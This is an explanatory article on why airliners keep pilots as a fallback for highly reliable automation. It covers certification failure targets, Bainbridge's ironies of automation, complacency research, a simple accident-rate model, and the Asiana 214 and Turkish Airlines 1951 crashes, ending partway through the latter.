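# Airline pilots as the fallback for highly reliable flight automation

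## How airliners are flown and what the pilots are for

Automatic systems control a modern airliner for most of a typical flight. They hold its height and speed, follow the planned route and, at airports with the right equipment, can land it in fog. Two pilots still sit at the controls, and airlines pay for the pilots' training and rest. Much of their work in cruise is monitoring equipment that almost never fails.

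Airliners carry pilots for two reasons. Pilots do some work that nobody has automated, such as deciding how to get around a storm or where to land when the destination closes. They are also the fallback, meaning the person or system that takes over when the primary system cannot continue safely. It is hard to determine from evidence whether they do this well enough to make flights safer on balance, because the automation seldom fails and pilots make mistakes of their own.

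### One flight, from gate to gate

Pilots begin their work at the gate by entering data into the flight management computer, which stores the route and guides the aircraft along it. According to *On autopilot*, an explainer from Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, they enter the flight path, the intended altitude, and the speed and direction of the wind. They then taxi by hand, steering by sight and following controllers' instructions past other aircraft.

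On the runway, one pilot advances the thrust levers and keeps the aircraft straight. Autothrust, which controls engine power to hold a chosen speed or thrust, usually makes the fine adjustments. At a speed the crew has calculated beforehand, the pilot raises the nose, which is called rotation. During rotation, a display called the flight director shows the pilot which control inputs to make, but it does not make them.

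Automatic landing has been in service since the mid-1960s because it lets aircraft arrive in poor visibility, as FlightGlobal notes, while takeoff has stayed manual. On 30 November 2026, however, Embraer announced that Brazil's aviation agency had certified an automatic takeoff system for its E195-E2 jet. According to Airways' *Embraer Wins Brazilian Approval for E195-E2 Automatic Takeoff*, the system performs the rotation and the initial climb. The pilots still keep the aircraft on the runway centreline, with some assistance, and use the rotation speed to check that the system acts when it should. Embraer did not say when an airline would start using it, and Brazilian approval does not by itself permit its use in the United States.

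Soon after takeoff the crew switches on the autopilot, which moves the control surfaces to hold or change the aircraft's attitude and path. *Meet George*, an article on the travel site The Points Guy based on interviews with airline pilots, reports that some airlines allow this from 400 feet above the ground, though most pilots wait longer. Pilots may switch it on early because of storms or crowded airspace. They must use it above 28,000 feet, because aircraft there pass one another with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation.

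In cruise, the autopilot, autothrust and flight management computer can together follow the route for hours. The crew tracks fuel and weather, talks to controllers and changes the plan when it no longer fits. If a passenger falls seriously ill or an engine fails, the captain decides whether to divert and where. Outside the airlines, an automated system can now make that choice, but only if the pilot becomes incapacitated. Air Data News' *Embraer Phenom 300EV becomes first light jet certified with Emergency Autoland* describes an emergency system for a small business jet that selects an airport and runway, communicates with air traffic control and lands the aircraft. It gives the occupants a fallback they would otherwise lack, whereas an airliner already has a second pilot.

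Descent and approach may be automatic or manual, and most landings end with a pilot's hands on the controls.

Two pilots share this work. The pilot flying controls the flight path, while the pilot monitoring checks it and handles other tasks, such as the radio. The captain and first officer can each take either role. *Flightpath Management* (2022), guidance to airlines from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), treats the pilot flying as controlling the aircraft whether the automatic systems are on or off. The pilot monitoring has to be ready to intervene, and both have to know where the aircraft is going and be able to fly it there by hand. Airliners have usually had a cockpit crew of two since airlines eliminated the flight engineer, a third crew member who managed the engines and other systems.

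Manual flying can still involve some automation. The FAA encourages pilots to practise with several combinations of equipment, such as the autopilot off but the flight director and autothrust on, or all three off. A pilot who follows a flight director's commands is flying manually, but a computer has worked out what the pilot should do. With all three off, the pilot must also judge speed, height and distance from the basic instruments.

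According to the FAA, pilots fly manually for a small portion of flight time on average, usually only during takeoff and landing. Rice and Winter (2019), in *Despite Consumer Worries, the Future of Aviation Will Be More Automated*, gave an average of three to six minutes a flight for larger aircraft. That figure is only a rough guide, since it is several years old and comes from a general article. The percentage also varies with the length of the flight, as six minutes is 10% of a one-hour flight but 1% of a ten-hour one. Minutes at the controls are a poor measure of how far a flight depends on its crew, because pilots also change the aircraft's path when they type in a new altitude.

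### Modes, protections and the handover

An autopilot follows whatever target the pilots set. They set it by choosing modes, the settings that determine what the automation is meant to achieve. Air & Space Magazine's *Let George Fly the Plane* explains that the pilot sets inputs throughout the flight for a lateral mode, which governs direction, and a vertical mode, which governs climb and descent.

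The choice of mode matters because it changes how the aircraft responds to the same conditions. Suppose the engines lose power during a climb. In a mode that holds a fixed airspeed, the autopilot lowers the nose to keep the speed, and the climb becomes shallower. In a mode that holds a fixed rate of climb, the autopilot keeps the nose up, and the aircraft may slow down. Each response is correct for its mode, but a pilot who believes the first mode is active when the second is will expect the wrong one. This false belief is called mode confusion. Some modes also change without a new command, for example when the aircraft reaches a selected altitude and the autopilot levels off.

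Flight envelope protection reverses the usual arrangement by making the software a fallback for the pilot. The software keeps the aircraft within its envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads at which it can fly safely. Part of this protection limits the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, because beyond a critical angle the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2017) for the Embraer ERJ 190-300 cover a function that limits this angle during normal low-speed flight and that the crew cannot override, however hard they pull back on the controls.

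Both the autopilot and the protections depend on measurements. Airliners derive airspeed, for example, from air pressure at small probes on the outside of the fuselage. Ice can block a probe and make the indicated speed wrong even though the true speed has not changed. An autopilot that acted on a false low reading would push the nose down to gain speed the aircraft did not need. To prevent this, designers fit several independent probes, and computers compare their readings. If one of three readings differs, the computers reject it and use the two that agree. If two are wrong, or all three differ, the comparison no longer identifies the right value.

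At that point, airliner autopilots are generally designed to disconnect and sound a warning rather than continue on data that may be false. The handover is the moment when automation stops controlling the aircraft and the pilots must take over. On some aircraft the same loss of data also removes part of the envelope protection, so the pilots are left with an aircraft that is easier to mishandle and instruments they cannot fully trust. They can still fly it safely by setting an engine power and nose attitude that they know will produce a reasonable speed. The FAA requires airlines to train pilots to fly manually without reliable airspeed.

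Equipment that is working properly can still receive bad data. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, found that reports of jammed satellite-navigation signals rose 67% between 2023 and 2025, and that reports of GPS spoofing, in which a transmitter sends false signals, rose 193%. The loss of a signal to jamming is usually apparent, but spoofing can supply a wrong position that looks valid. Other navigation equipment provides a check, but the crew may have to decide which source to believe.

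### What "one in a billion" covers

The figure of one in a billion comes from the rules for certifying aircraft systems, and it means something much narrower than a billion hours of safe flight without pilots. It is the figure people most often cite to support the idea that automation is so reliable that having pilots as a fallback is a formality.

Engineers begin by listing failure conditions, the states that one or more failures can produce, such as losing all displays of airspeed. They classify each by its effects. The more severe the effects, the rarer the condition has to be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives these classes and limits:

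| Class | Effect on the aircraft and occupants | Effect on the pilots | Highest average probability per flight hour, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | Slightly more work | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, perhaps injuries | Significantly more work | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | So much work that no one can rely on them to do it accurately or completely | 1 in 10 million |
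| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Death or incapacitation | 1 in 1 billion |

Besides meeting the numerical target, the design must not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however low its calculated probability. The manufacturer must also support the calculation with engineering judgement.

The billion has a rather homely origin, which the FAA recounts. In the 1960s British regulators working on Concorde took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours. They estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of these, which gave a ceiling of one in 10 million for all systems-related catastrophes together. Checking the total proved impractical. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

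10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The limit applies to each condition separately. Assuming an average flight of two and a half hours, the world's airlines fly a little under 100 million hours a year. One condition exactly at the limit would occur about once in ten years across the whole fleet, so a hundred such conditions would cause about ten catastrophes a year. Actual systems do much better than that, since airlines have lately averaged about six fatal accidents a year from all causes. But the certification limit alone does not guarantee this, and the FAA says explicitly that its values are not accident-rate goals.

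The calculation covers only failures of the aircraft's systems, and by the British estimate nine in ten severe accidents had other causes. Software errors are also hard to account for, because engineers cannot test every state of a complex system. For these, the FAA accepts evidence of a disciplined development process, with more rigour where an error could do more harm.

Many of the calculations include the pilots' response to a failure. A manufacturer may count on that response if the pilots will recognise the failure, have time to act, and can do so without exceptional skill or strength. The manufacturer has to check these points with pilots and human factors specialists, sometimes in a simulator or in flight, and consider what happens if the crew gets it wrong. It does not have to put a number on the chance of crew error, which the FAA does not consider feasible at present. Once the response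 passes this review, the analysis can assume that the crew will carry it out satisfactorily.

Suppose a failure occurs once in 100,000 flight hours. If the crew notices the warning and follows a procedure, the failure adds work and reduces the safety margin. That is a major condition, and the design passes. If there are no pilots and nothing else can perform the procedure, the same failure destroys the aircraft. It is then catastrophic and has to be 10,000 times rarer. The components are as reliable as before, but the safety case relied on the crew to perform the procedure.

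Any system that replaced the pilots would therefore have to handle every such failure, as well as the weather, traffic and medical emergencies that the calculation did not cover. Demonstrating reliability on that scale is a separate problem.

Assumptions about how crews will respond also deserve more scrutiny than they have often had. In 2020 the US Congress instructed regulators to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and of pilots' response times to them. Flight recorders provide data to test such assumptions. Researchers at MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, used recorder data from 16,000 flights to measure how long crews took over each step of a recovery procedure, such as lowering the nose or adding power, and whether they followed the procedure as designed. This is better evidence than a specialist's opinion, but it works best for events common enough to leave many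 records, and aircraft are designed so that the failures that matter most for certification hardly ever happen.

### A reason that depends on results

All of this gives an instrumental reason for keeping pilots, which is that the results are better with them. That reason would no longer hold if aircraft without pilots had fewer accidents across the full range of conditions. Some people might instead value human flying for its own sake. A pilot may prize the craft, and some passengers may think it right that a person should be in command. These views do not depend on accident rates.

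Aviation regulators justify the pilot's role by its effect on safety. The FAA insists that pilots remain responsible for the flight path at all times, and the reason it gives is that poor flight path management has contributed to accidents and incidents. The standards for approving automatic takeoff also focus on safety. Conventional rules allow for differences in how pilots raise the nose. According to Airways, the proposed American standard instead addresses the largest deviations that sensor accuracy and system tolerances would produce. Brazil requires the takeoff distance with one engine inoperative to stay within the flight manual's figure even at the system's largest expected error. Neither standard protects manual control for its own sake. The general test for a new way of operating is an equivalent level of safety, meaning that it must be at least as safe as the present one.

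Airline flying today is very safe. IATA counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million, and eight of them were fatal. Over 2021–2025 there was one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights, compared with one for every 3.5 million in 2012–2016. Assuming two and a half hours per flight, the 2021–2025 rate is about one fatal accident in 14 million flight hours. This rate is about 70 times the limit for a single catastrophic failure condition, another sign that much of the risk lies outside any one system.

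The UN's aviation agency, ICAO, gives a different count for the same year, with 85 accidents, four of them fatal, according to figures reported by the Flight Safety Foundation. Its rate is 2.2 accidents per million departures. ICAO's *International Civil Aviation Organization analysis reveals major priorities for air transport safety* (2026) covers scheduled commercial flights, while IATA includes charters and cargo but leaves out damage below a set cost. Anyone comparing a future system with today's record would have to use one definition throughout.

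Deaths also vary widely from year to year. Deaths on board rose from 244 in 2024 to 394 in 2025, and two accidents accounted for more than 77% of the 2025 total. The most common accidents that year were tail strikes, landing gear events, runway excursions and ground damage. These cluster in the phases with the least height and time to spare, where any controller, human or automatic, would have the most trouble. Pilots also usually fly these phases by hand, but the clustering alone doesn't show that hand flying causes the accidents.

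The deeper difficulty is that all of these flights had pilots, and there is no comparable fleet of airliners without them whose accidents could be counted. When a system fails but the pilots handle it and land normally, the flight appears in the accident statistics only as another safe departure.

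## Why more reliable automation can leave pilots less able to help

One crew's safe landing after a failure is weak evidence that the next crew will cope. For more than forty years, psychologists have given reasons to expect that people will cope less well as failures become rarer. If they are right, more reliable automation makes pilots a weaker fallback while also making them seem less necessary.

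### The work that automation leaves behind

The best-known version of the argument is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. The paper is mainly about process plants, though it takes some examples from the flight deck. Four years earlier, operators' errors had contributed to the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. Barry Strauch, a retired American accident investigator, recalls in a 2017 tribute, also titled *Ironies of Automation*, that managers, designers and regulators responded by calling for operators to be taken out of such systems. Bainbridge replied that automation may increase the problems with human operators instead of removing them.

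Bainbridge argues that a designer who thinks people are unreliable will automate every task that engineers can specify, leaving the operator with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. Nobody chose those tasks because they suit a person. The history of the cockpit fits this pattern. According to a NASA presentation, *Human Factors of Automation In The Airline Cockpit*, autopilots (from 1914) and autothrottles (from 1945) took over moving the controls. Flight directors followed in the 1950s. In 1983, the year of Bainbridge's paper, flight management computers began to handle whole routes, and electronic monitors began to detect abnormal conditions and help deal with them. Pilots still had to watch all this equipment and step in when it malfunctioned or could not handle a situation.

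Taking over from automation requires skill at the controls. Bainbridge cited studies of plant operators who had to move a process from one steady level to another. Experienced operators made few adjustments and the output moved smoothly, while beginners overshot and corrected, so the output swung around the target. Knowing how far to move a control, and when, is a skill that fades without use, so a once-skilled operator who now only watches may perform like a beginner. He will also have trouble reading the results, because an odd response could come from a fault in the plant or from his own clumsy input. He has to take over when something has already gone wrong and the job calls for more skill than usual.

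Diagnosis depends on knowledge, which people retrieve easily only if they use it often. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace practice, because people learn how a process works by acting on it and seeing what happens. She suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of staff who had once run them by hand, and that no one could expect later generations to have those skills. A pilot who joined an airline at 22 in the year she published would be 65 now, so today's pilots belong to those later generations.

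Operators also need an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing. Those who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. The picture they built up consisted more of predictions and decisions about what to do next than of readings. Someone who has to act at once has much less information to work with. A pilot in cruise has at least been sitting in front of the instruments, but may not have been working out what to do if the autopilot disconnected in the next minute.

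Bainbridge thought monitoring automation was a nearly hopeless job for people. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. An alarm therefore has to detect problems, and someone then has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Operators also cannot check a computer's decisions as they happen, because companies install computers to consider more factors than a person can, and to do so faster. Bainbridge wrote that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task", since the operator can only judge whether the outcome seems acceptable.

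Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. An autopilot, for example, can hold the wings level against a slowly growing imbalance until it can no longer correct for it and disconnects, leaving the pilots with an aircraft that is already hard to control. This is why Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

She called the resulting job "very boring but very responsible". At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

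Some of her remedies suit aviation better than others. A plant can often shut itself down, but an aircraft in flight must stay under control until it lands. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. For slower ones, operators could gain time with manual responses made second nature by frequent practice in a realistic simulator. She also suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift. But no simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has foreseen, and no written procedures cover every case. She found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence.

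Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training that person. An airline that invests this way spends the most on the skill its pilots use least, and sees the least benefit from that training in any given year.

### Complacency and being out of the loop

People monitoring automation can miss problems because of complacency, which researchers define as checking the automation less often than its reliability warrants. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention.

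This makes complacency seem less like laziness than the word suggests. A pilot who has to answer a radio call and plan around a storm must take attention from something else, and the obvious choice is the equipment that has worked on every previous flight. Each such choice is sensible on its own, and becomes more so as the equipment improves. The NASA presentation describes a similar problem, in which pilots do other cockpit tasks to avoid staring at instruments for long periods, and those tasks then cause lapses in monitoring.

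Being out of the loop is a different problem, because it can affect even a pilot who is looking in the right place. A pilot flying by hand makes an input, sees how the aircraft responds and adjusts, many times a minute. A pilot monitoring the automation sees the same instruments but doesn't test how the aircraft responds, so he may have poorer situation awareness, which is psychologists' term for a grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. In an early laboratory comparison by Wickens and Kessel, which Strauch cites, people detected failures better when they controlled a system themselves than when they monitored an automatic one.

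The engineer Mica Endsley, who helped develop the idea of situation awareness, called this pattern the automation conundrum. *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) argues that as designers add autonomy to a system and make it more reliable, its operators become less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over when they have to. Reliability itself is part of the problem. An autopilot that disconnected once an hour would be a nuisance, but its pilots would be ready to take over.

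These losses develop over different periods, and a remedy for one may not help with another. Attention can lapse within minutes, while knowledge and handling skill fade over months or years, or never form at all. A good simulator session does not keep a pilot alert in the sixth hour of a later night flight, and an alert pilot may still have forgotten how to fly the aircraft when its instruments might be wrong.

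### How far the theory holds

The theory predicts that more automation will improve results while it works and worsen them when it fails. Researchers nicknamed this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments that varied the degree of automation (DOA), as they describe in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). With more automation, people performed better and had less work in routine conditions, but they performed worse and had poorer situation awareness when the automation failed. Wickens and colleagues accept that this evidence is limited because few of the experiments used real operators in complex settings and most of the participants were students.

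Jamieson and Skraaning tried to fill that gap in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), which tested expert operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant. The crews ran test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, either manually or with one of three degrees of computer assistance. More assistance did not make them worse at handling a fault, and it improved their awareness on the researchers' measure. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

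Wickens and colleagues objected that the study was not a proper test. A valve in the plant had failed, while the computer aid kept working. There were only eight crews, perhaps too few to reveal a difference. The awareness measure covered which readings were important, not their current values. The operators' own ratings also suggested that they felt further out of the loop with more automation. Even so, Wickens and colleagues left open whether the effect holds for complex systems at work.

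Their point about the valve matters a good deal for aircraft. If an engine fails and the autopilot keeps flying, the crew has more time to think. Bainbridge herself cited a study in which pilots reported that, with the autopilot on, they planned more deeply during emergencies with the aircraft but less deeply in abnormal environmental conditions, presumably because the autopilot was dealing with those. The theory applies most directly to emergencies in which the automation itself shuts off or acts on bad data, so it doesn't show that automation makes crews worse in emergencies generally.

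Skill loss is also less uniform than Bainbridge's account implies. According to the NASA presentation, hand-eye skills persist if pilots once learned them well, but recalling procedures and reasoning through a problem need regular practice. The presentation also criticizes airlines for rehearsing each type of abnormal event with a single example. Pilots may learn that example without acquiring a skill that carries over to variants, and more practice of the same kind would not fix this.

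Poor displays may be part of the problem. In *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, Randall Mumaw argues that cockpit interfaces often leave crews with a wrong or incomplete understanding of the automation, even when it works as designed. He wants the interface to show the automation's goal, whether it is close to a limit, whether its data are valid and how to intervene. If he is right, better design could restore much of the crews' awareness, so they need not become less able to help as automation improves. Bainbridge would probably have agreed only in part. She favoured better displays, but warned that an operator won't watch a display of something that almost never goes wrong.

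A more recent revision, *The ironies of human factors* (2025), criticizes the habit of treating variation in human performance as a liability that training, procedures and automation should control. Those measures also depend on people's ability to adapt, since someone has to apply them to situations their designers did not foresee. This suggests a trade-off for pilots. Strict procedures should reduce mistakes on ordinary flights, but a crew that only ever follows procedures may be less able to help when none of them fits.

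None of these revisions overturns the central argument, and Strauch, looking back after 34 years, judged the problems still unresolved. But the argument is about how well people perform once automation has failed, so it does not imply that flying becomes more dangerous overall. Fatal accidents have become rarer while airliners have remained highly automated, as one would expect if automation failures declined faster than crews' ability to handle them.

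### When pilots stop making flights safer

Whether pilots help on balance depends on how these quantities compare. Thomas Sheridan and Raja Parasuraman gave an early formal treatment in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, published in 2000. Their method compares a person and an automatic system at detecting failures, using how often each misses a real failure, how often each raises a false alarm, how common failures are and what each kind of mistake costs. A simpler version, which counts only accidents, is enough to show the problem with pilots. It needs three quantities:

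- L is the rate of events that the automation cannot survive alone.
- s is the chance that the pilots save a flight when such an event occurs.
- c is the rate of accidents that only pilots cause, meaning accidents that would not have happened without them.

Without pilots, every event in L ends in an accident, so the accident rate is L. With pilots, the rate is made up of the events they fail to save and the accidents they cause:

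accident rate with pilots = L(1 − s) + c

Subtracting this from L leaves Ls − c, so pilots make flights safer only if Ls, the rate of accidents they avert, is greater than c. This means s must be greater than c/L. If L falls below c, even a crew that saved every flight would add more accidents than it averted.

The following figures are invented, and show accidents per million flight hours.

| Invented case | L | s | c | Without pilots | With pilots |
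|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Better automation, same skill | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.34 |
| Same automation, less skill | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Better automation, less skill | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Better automation, less skill, fewer accidents caused by pilots | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

At the starting point, pilots cut the accident rate from 1 to 0.4. Suppose engineers then reduce L to 0.4, and lack of practice lowers s to 0.5. The rate is now 0.5 with pilots and 0.4 without them, so pilots cause more accidents than they prevent. With only one of these changes, pilots would still reduce the rate, slightly if only the automation improved and by 0.2 if only their skill declined.

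In the same example, the accident rate at the airline that keeps its pilots rose from 0.4 to 0.5 even though the automation improved. L fell to two-fifths of its old value, but the share of events that crews failed to save rose fivefold, from 10% to 50%. This illustrates Bainbridge's irony, though it requires a steep loss of skill. If s had fallen only to 0.8, the rate with pilots would have been 0.38, slightly below both the original rate and the rate without pilots, which are each 0.4.

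The last row helps explain why better automation has not made pilots redundant. Automation changes c as well as L. Flight envelope protection lowers c by stopping some mistakes from becoming accidents, and in the example a fall in c to 0.1 is enough to make pilots worth having again, despite their reduced skill. Other features raise c, for instance by giving pilots more modes to mix up.

### Why the sums are hard to do for real

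The model shows why two common arguments against keeping pilots fail. Pilots may still be needed even if automation hardly ever fails, because they may cause accidents even more rarely than it fails. And although pilots cause many of the accidents that still happen, this doesn't show that they should be removed, because the count leaves out the accidents they avert. Deciding whether to keep pilots requires values for L, s and c, which can't be derived from theory.

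The accident record doesn't give these values directly either. The recent rate of one fatal accident in about 14 million flight hours, or 0.07 per million, is the total for flights with pilots, and very different values can produce it, so we can't tell them apart from the total alone. In one invented example, L is 0.5, s is 0.9 and c is 0.02, which gives a total of 0.07, and removing the pilots would make fatal accidents about seven times as common. In another, L is 0.04, s is 0.5 and c is 0.05, which gives the same total, but removing the pilots would cut it to 0.04.

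Sorting accidents by cause narrows the range but still requires a difficult judgement. Suppose a sensor fails, the autopilot disconnects and the crew loses control. The accident counts towards L if an aircraft without pilots would also have crashed, and towards c if it would have flown on safely. But today's autopilots disconnect because their designers expected a pilot to be there, and an aircraft designed to fly without one would have to do something else. The value of L therefore depends on how well somebody builds an aircraft that no airline operates.

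The chance of a rescue also depends on the event. Suppose that, at the invented starting point, 0.6 of the events in L were simple failures that crews always handled and the other 0.4 were hard ones that they handled three times in four, for an average of 0.9. Engineers will probably automate the response to the simple failures first. L then falls to 0.4 and s to 0.75, although no pilot has lost any skill. With c still at 0.3, the accident rate is 0.4 with or without pilots. A falling success rate may thus mean only that automation now handles the easy failures, in which case more practice at the controls might not restore it.

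Finally, the model leaves out events that pilots prevent before they start. A crew that takes on extra fuel or turns early to avoid a storm may keep the flight out of L. In the invented case where pilots had become a net source of accidents, suppose that their planning also prevented 0.2 events per million hours. The rate without pilots would then be 0.6 rather than 0.4, so keeping them, with a rate of 0.5, would be safer. Researchers have tried to estimate how often crews prevent events this way from records of ordinary flights, but an avoided storm may appear in those records only as a small change of heading.

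## Accidents in which crews misread the automation or had to fight it

When an autopilot disconnects and sounds a warning, the pilots at least know that they have to fly. In some accidents, however, the automation stayed on, and the crew either misunderstood what it was doing or fought it. Pilots then have to recognize that something needs correcting before they can act as a fallback.

### The research on automation surprises

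Much of the vocabulary for these accidents comes from Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied cockpit automation at Ohio State University in the 1990s. For *Pilot Interaction with Cockpit Automation* (1992), they surveyed 135 airline pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 and watched crews learning to use its flight management computer. Pilots described the automation doing things they had not expected, or failing to do things they had expected.

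In a second study, published in 1994, Sarter and Woods had 20 pilots of the same aircraft type fly a simulated trip with tasks and events chosen to test the pilots' understanding of the automation. The pilots had difficulty mainly in unusual situations with little time to think. Sarter and Woods traced most of these difficulties to pilots losing track of the active mode and to gaps in their knowledge of how the modes worked together.

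Both studies used the same type of aircraft, so the trouble might have been specific to its design. Sarter and Woods therefore collected accounts from 167 pilots of the Airbus A320, whose automation could do more without instruction, and later ran 18 A320 pilots through a full simulated flight. The automation still surprised pilots. In the simulator, Sarter and Woods also found more situations in which pilots could intervene late, or not at all, when the automation did something undesirable.

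Sarter and Woods explained that a simple machine changes state only when its operator touches it, whereas airliner automation can also change mode by itself or as a side effect of a pilot's input elsewhere. The cockpit display shows the change as a few letters at the top of the screen, where a pilot who did not expect a change has little reason to look. Sarter and Woods called knowledge of the current and upcoming modes "mode awareness". They treated its loss as a failure of coordination between people and machines that better design could reduce, not simply as carelessness.

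Surveys like these show that surprises are widespread, but they don't measure how often surprises happen per flight. Hardly any of the surprises pilots described ended in an accident.

### Asiana 214: how the autothrottle stopped protecting speed

Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, struck a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco on 6 July 2013. Three of the 307 people on board died. The weather was clear and the aircraft had no relevant fault. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

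The radio beam that normally guides aircraft down to that runway was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent themselves. Lacagnina (2014) recounts in *Mismanaged Descent* that the pilot flying was an experienced captain with only 33.5 hours of airline flying in the 777. The pilot monitoring was on his first flight as an instructor, and a third pilot observed from behind them. Controllers told the crew to hold 180 knots until five nautical miles from the airport. At that point the aircraft was 400 feet too high, and the crew had to lose height and speed at the same time. Test pilots who later started from the same position in a simulator could not stabilise the approach by 500 feet without exceeding Asiana's limits on descent rate.

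The autothrottle, which is Boeing's name for autothrust, was on throughout. The NTSB's chronology, reproduced by Albright, a pilot who publishes accident case studies, shows how it came to leave the engines at idle:

1. About 84 seconds before impact, the pilot flying selected a mode called flight level change, apparently to descend faster. This mode takes the aircraft up or down to whatever altitude the pilots have selected. They had already selected 3,000 feet, in case they had to abandon the landing, and the aircraft was at about 1,550 feet. The autopilot therefore raised the nose, and the autothrottle began to add power for a climb.
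2. About three seconds later he disconnected the autopilot, and he pulled the thrust levers back to idle against the autothrottle.
3. This override switched the autothrottle to a mode called HOLD, 77 seconds before impact. In HOLD the motors that move the levers have no power, so the levers stay where the pilot leaves them. The word HOLD appeared on the displays, but none of the three pilots noticed it.
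4. He then called for the flight director to be off. Asiana crews had an informal habit of switching both pilots' flight directors off and then turning the monitoring pilot's back on. With the autopilot disconnected, having both off at once would have returned the autothrottle to controlling speed. The instructor switched off only one.
5. At 500 feet, 35 seconds before impact, the speed was 137 knots, exactly the target. But the engines were still at idle and the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet a minute, against the 700 or so that it needed. The speed was passing through 137 on its way down.
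6. At about 200 feet the instructor saw 120 knots and wondered whether the autothrottle was working. He pushed the levers forward about seven seconds before impact, too late for the engines to lift the aircraft clear.

The 777 had a feature meant for this situation, but it does not work when the autothrottle is in HOLD. According to the NTSB's operations investigator, Cox, in *Automation exceptions and flight path management*, an autothrottle that is not engaged will normally "wake up" and restore the selected speed if the aircraft stays eight knots below its reference landing speed for one second. On this flight the threshold was 124 knots, which the aircraft reached about 20 seconds before impact. Tests indicated that even a climb begun 11 seconds before impact would probably have cleared the ground, so the feature might well have prevented the crash if it had worked in HOLD. A 2023 article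 from the trade publisher Informa Markets points out the odd result that the autothrottle would have woken up if the pilot had disconnected it completely, but did not because it was still connected and in HOLD.

The pilot flying told investigators he believed the autothrottle would always maintain the selected speed. He had come from the A320, which adds thrust when the speed gets too low, and he thought the 777 had a similar protection. Several other Asiana pilots and instructors also misunderstood the system. Boeing's manual was unclear about when the autothrottle would not maintain speed, and the airline's training slides left this out, but one instructor who had encountered the behaviour several times did teach it, including to the pilot flying. Lowy and Mendoza (2014) reported for the Associated Press that American and European regulators had warned Boeing about the behaviour before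 the crash.

It is harder to explain why nobody acted on the airspeed. Cox calculates that 28 seconds passed between the speed dropping below target and the thrust levers moving forward, on a sunny day with the runway in full view. The NTSB attributed the poor monitoring to expectation, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. It also thought that more practice flying the 777 by hand would most likely have led the pilot to notice the falling speed and add power. Albright disagrees that over-reliance was the main problem and blames weak skill at visual approaches, poor knowledge of the equipment and junior pilots' reluctance to challenge a senior captain. These explanations overlap, and the recorder data cannot establish how much each factor contributed. The data do show that the automation worked as designed and that a pilot's inputs removed its protection.

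Training is one response, and the FAA now gives airlines guidance on procedures for mode awareness. In 2013, a working group of regulators, industry and researchers recommended that designers also reduce the number and complexity of modes, according to SKYbrary's *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*.

### Turkish Airlines 1951: a false height that the automation accepted

Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800, also lost speed with its engines at idle, but in this case a faulty instrument started the trouble. The aircraft crashed about 1.5 kilometres short of a runway at Amsterdam on 25 February 2009, killing nine of the 135 people on board, including all three pilots. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) describes the sequence of events almost second by second.

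The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground by timing the return of a radio signal. The left one read −8 feet while the aircraft was still high in the air. The system classed this reading as valid, so the autothrottle kept using it instead of switching to the right altimeter, which was working and gave the active autopilot its height.

Just before a normal touchdown, the autothrottle enters "retard flare" mode, which closes the throttles. The mode engages when the radio height is below 27 feet, the flaps are out far enough, the autothrottle is controlling speed, and the aircraft is no longer holding or heading for a selected altitude. The false height reading met the first condition long before the aircraft was near the ground. When the crew left 2,000 feet to descend towards the runway, the aircraft met the last condition too, and the engines went to idle.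 Once the aircraft was on the approach path, the autopilot kept raising the nose to hold it there as the speed fell.

The crew had several clues. A landing gear warning sounded five times during the approach, and the captain's display showed −8 feet. The captain remarked on the radio altimeter, and later so did the safety pilot, an extra pilot on board because the first officer was still in training. From the start of the descent, both pilots' displays showed RETARD. But nothing in their manuals or training connected a bad altimeter with the autothrottle. Controllers had also lined the aircraft up close to the runway and above the normal path, so the crew needed to slow down and descend anyway and would have expected to see idle power.

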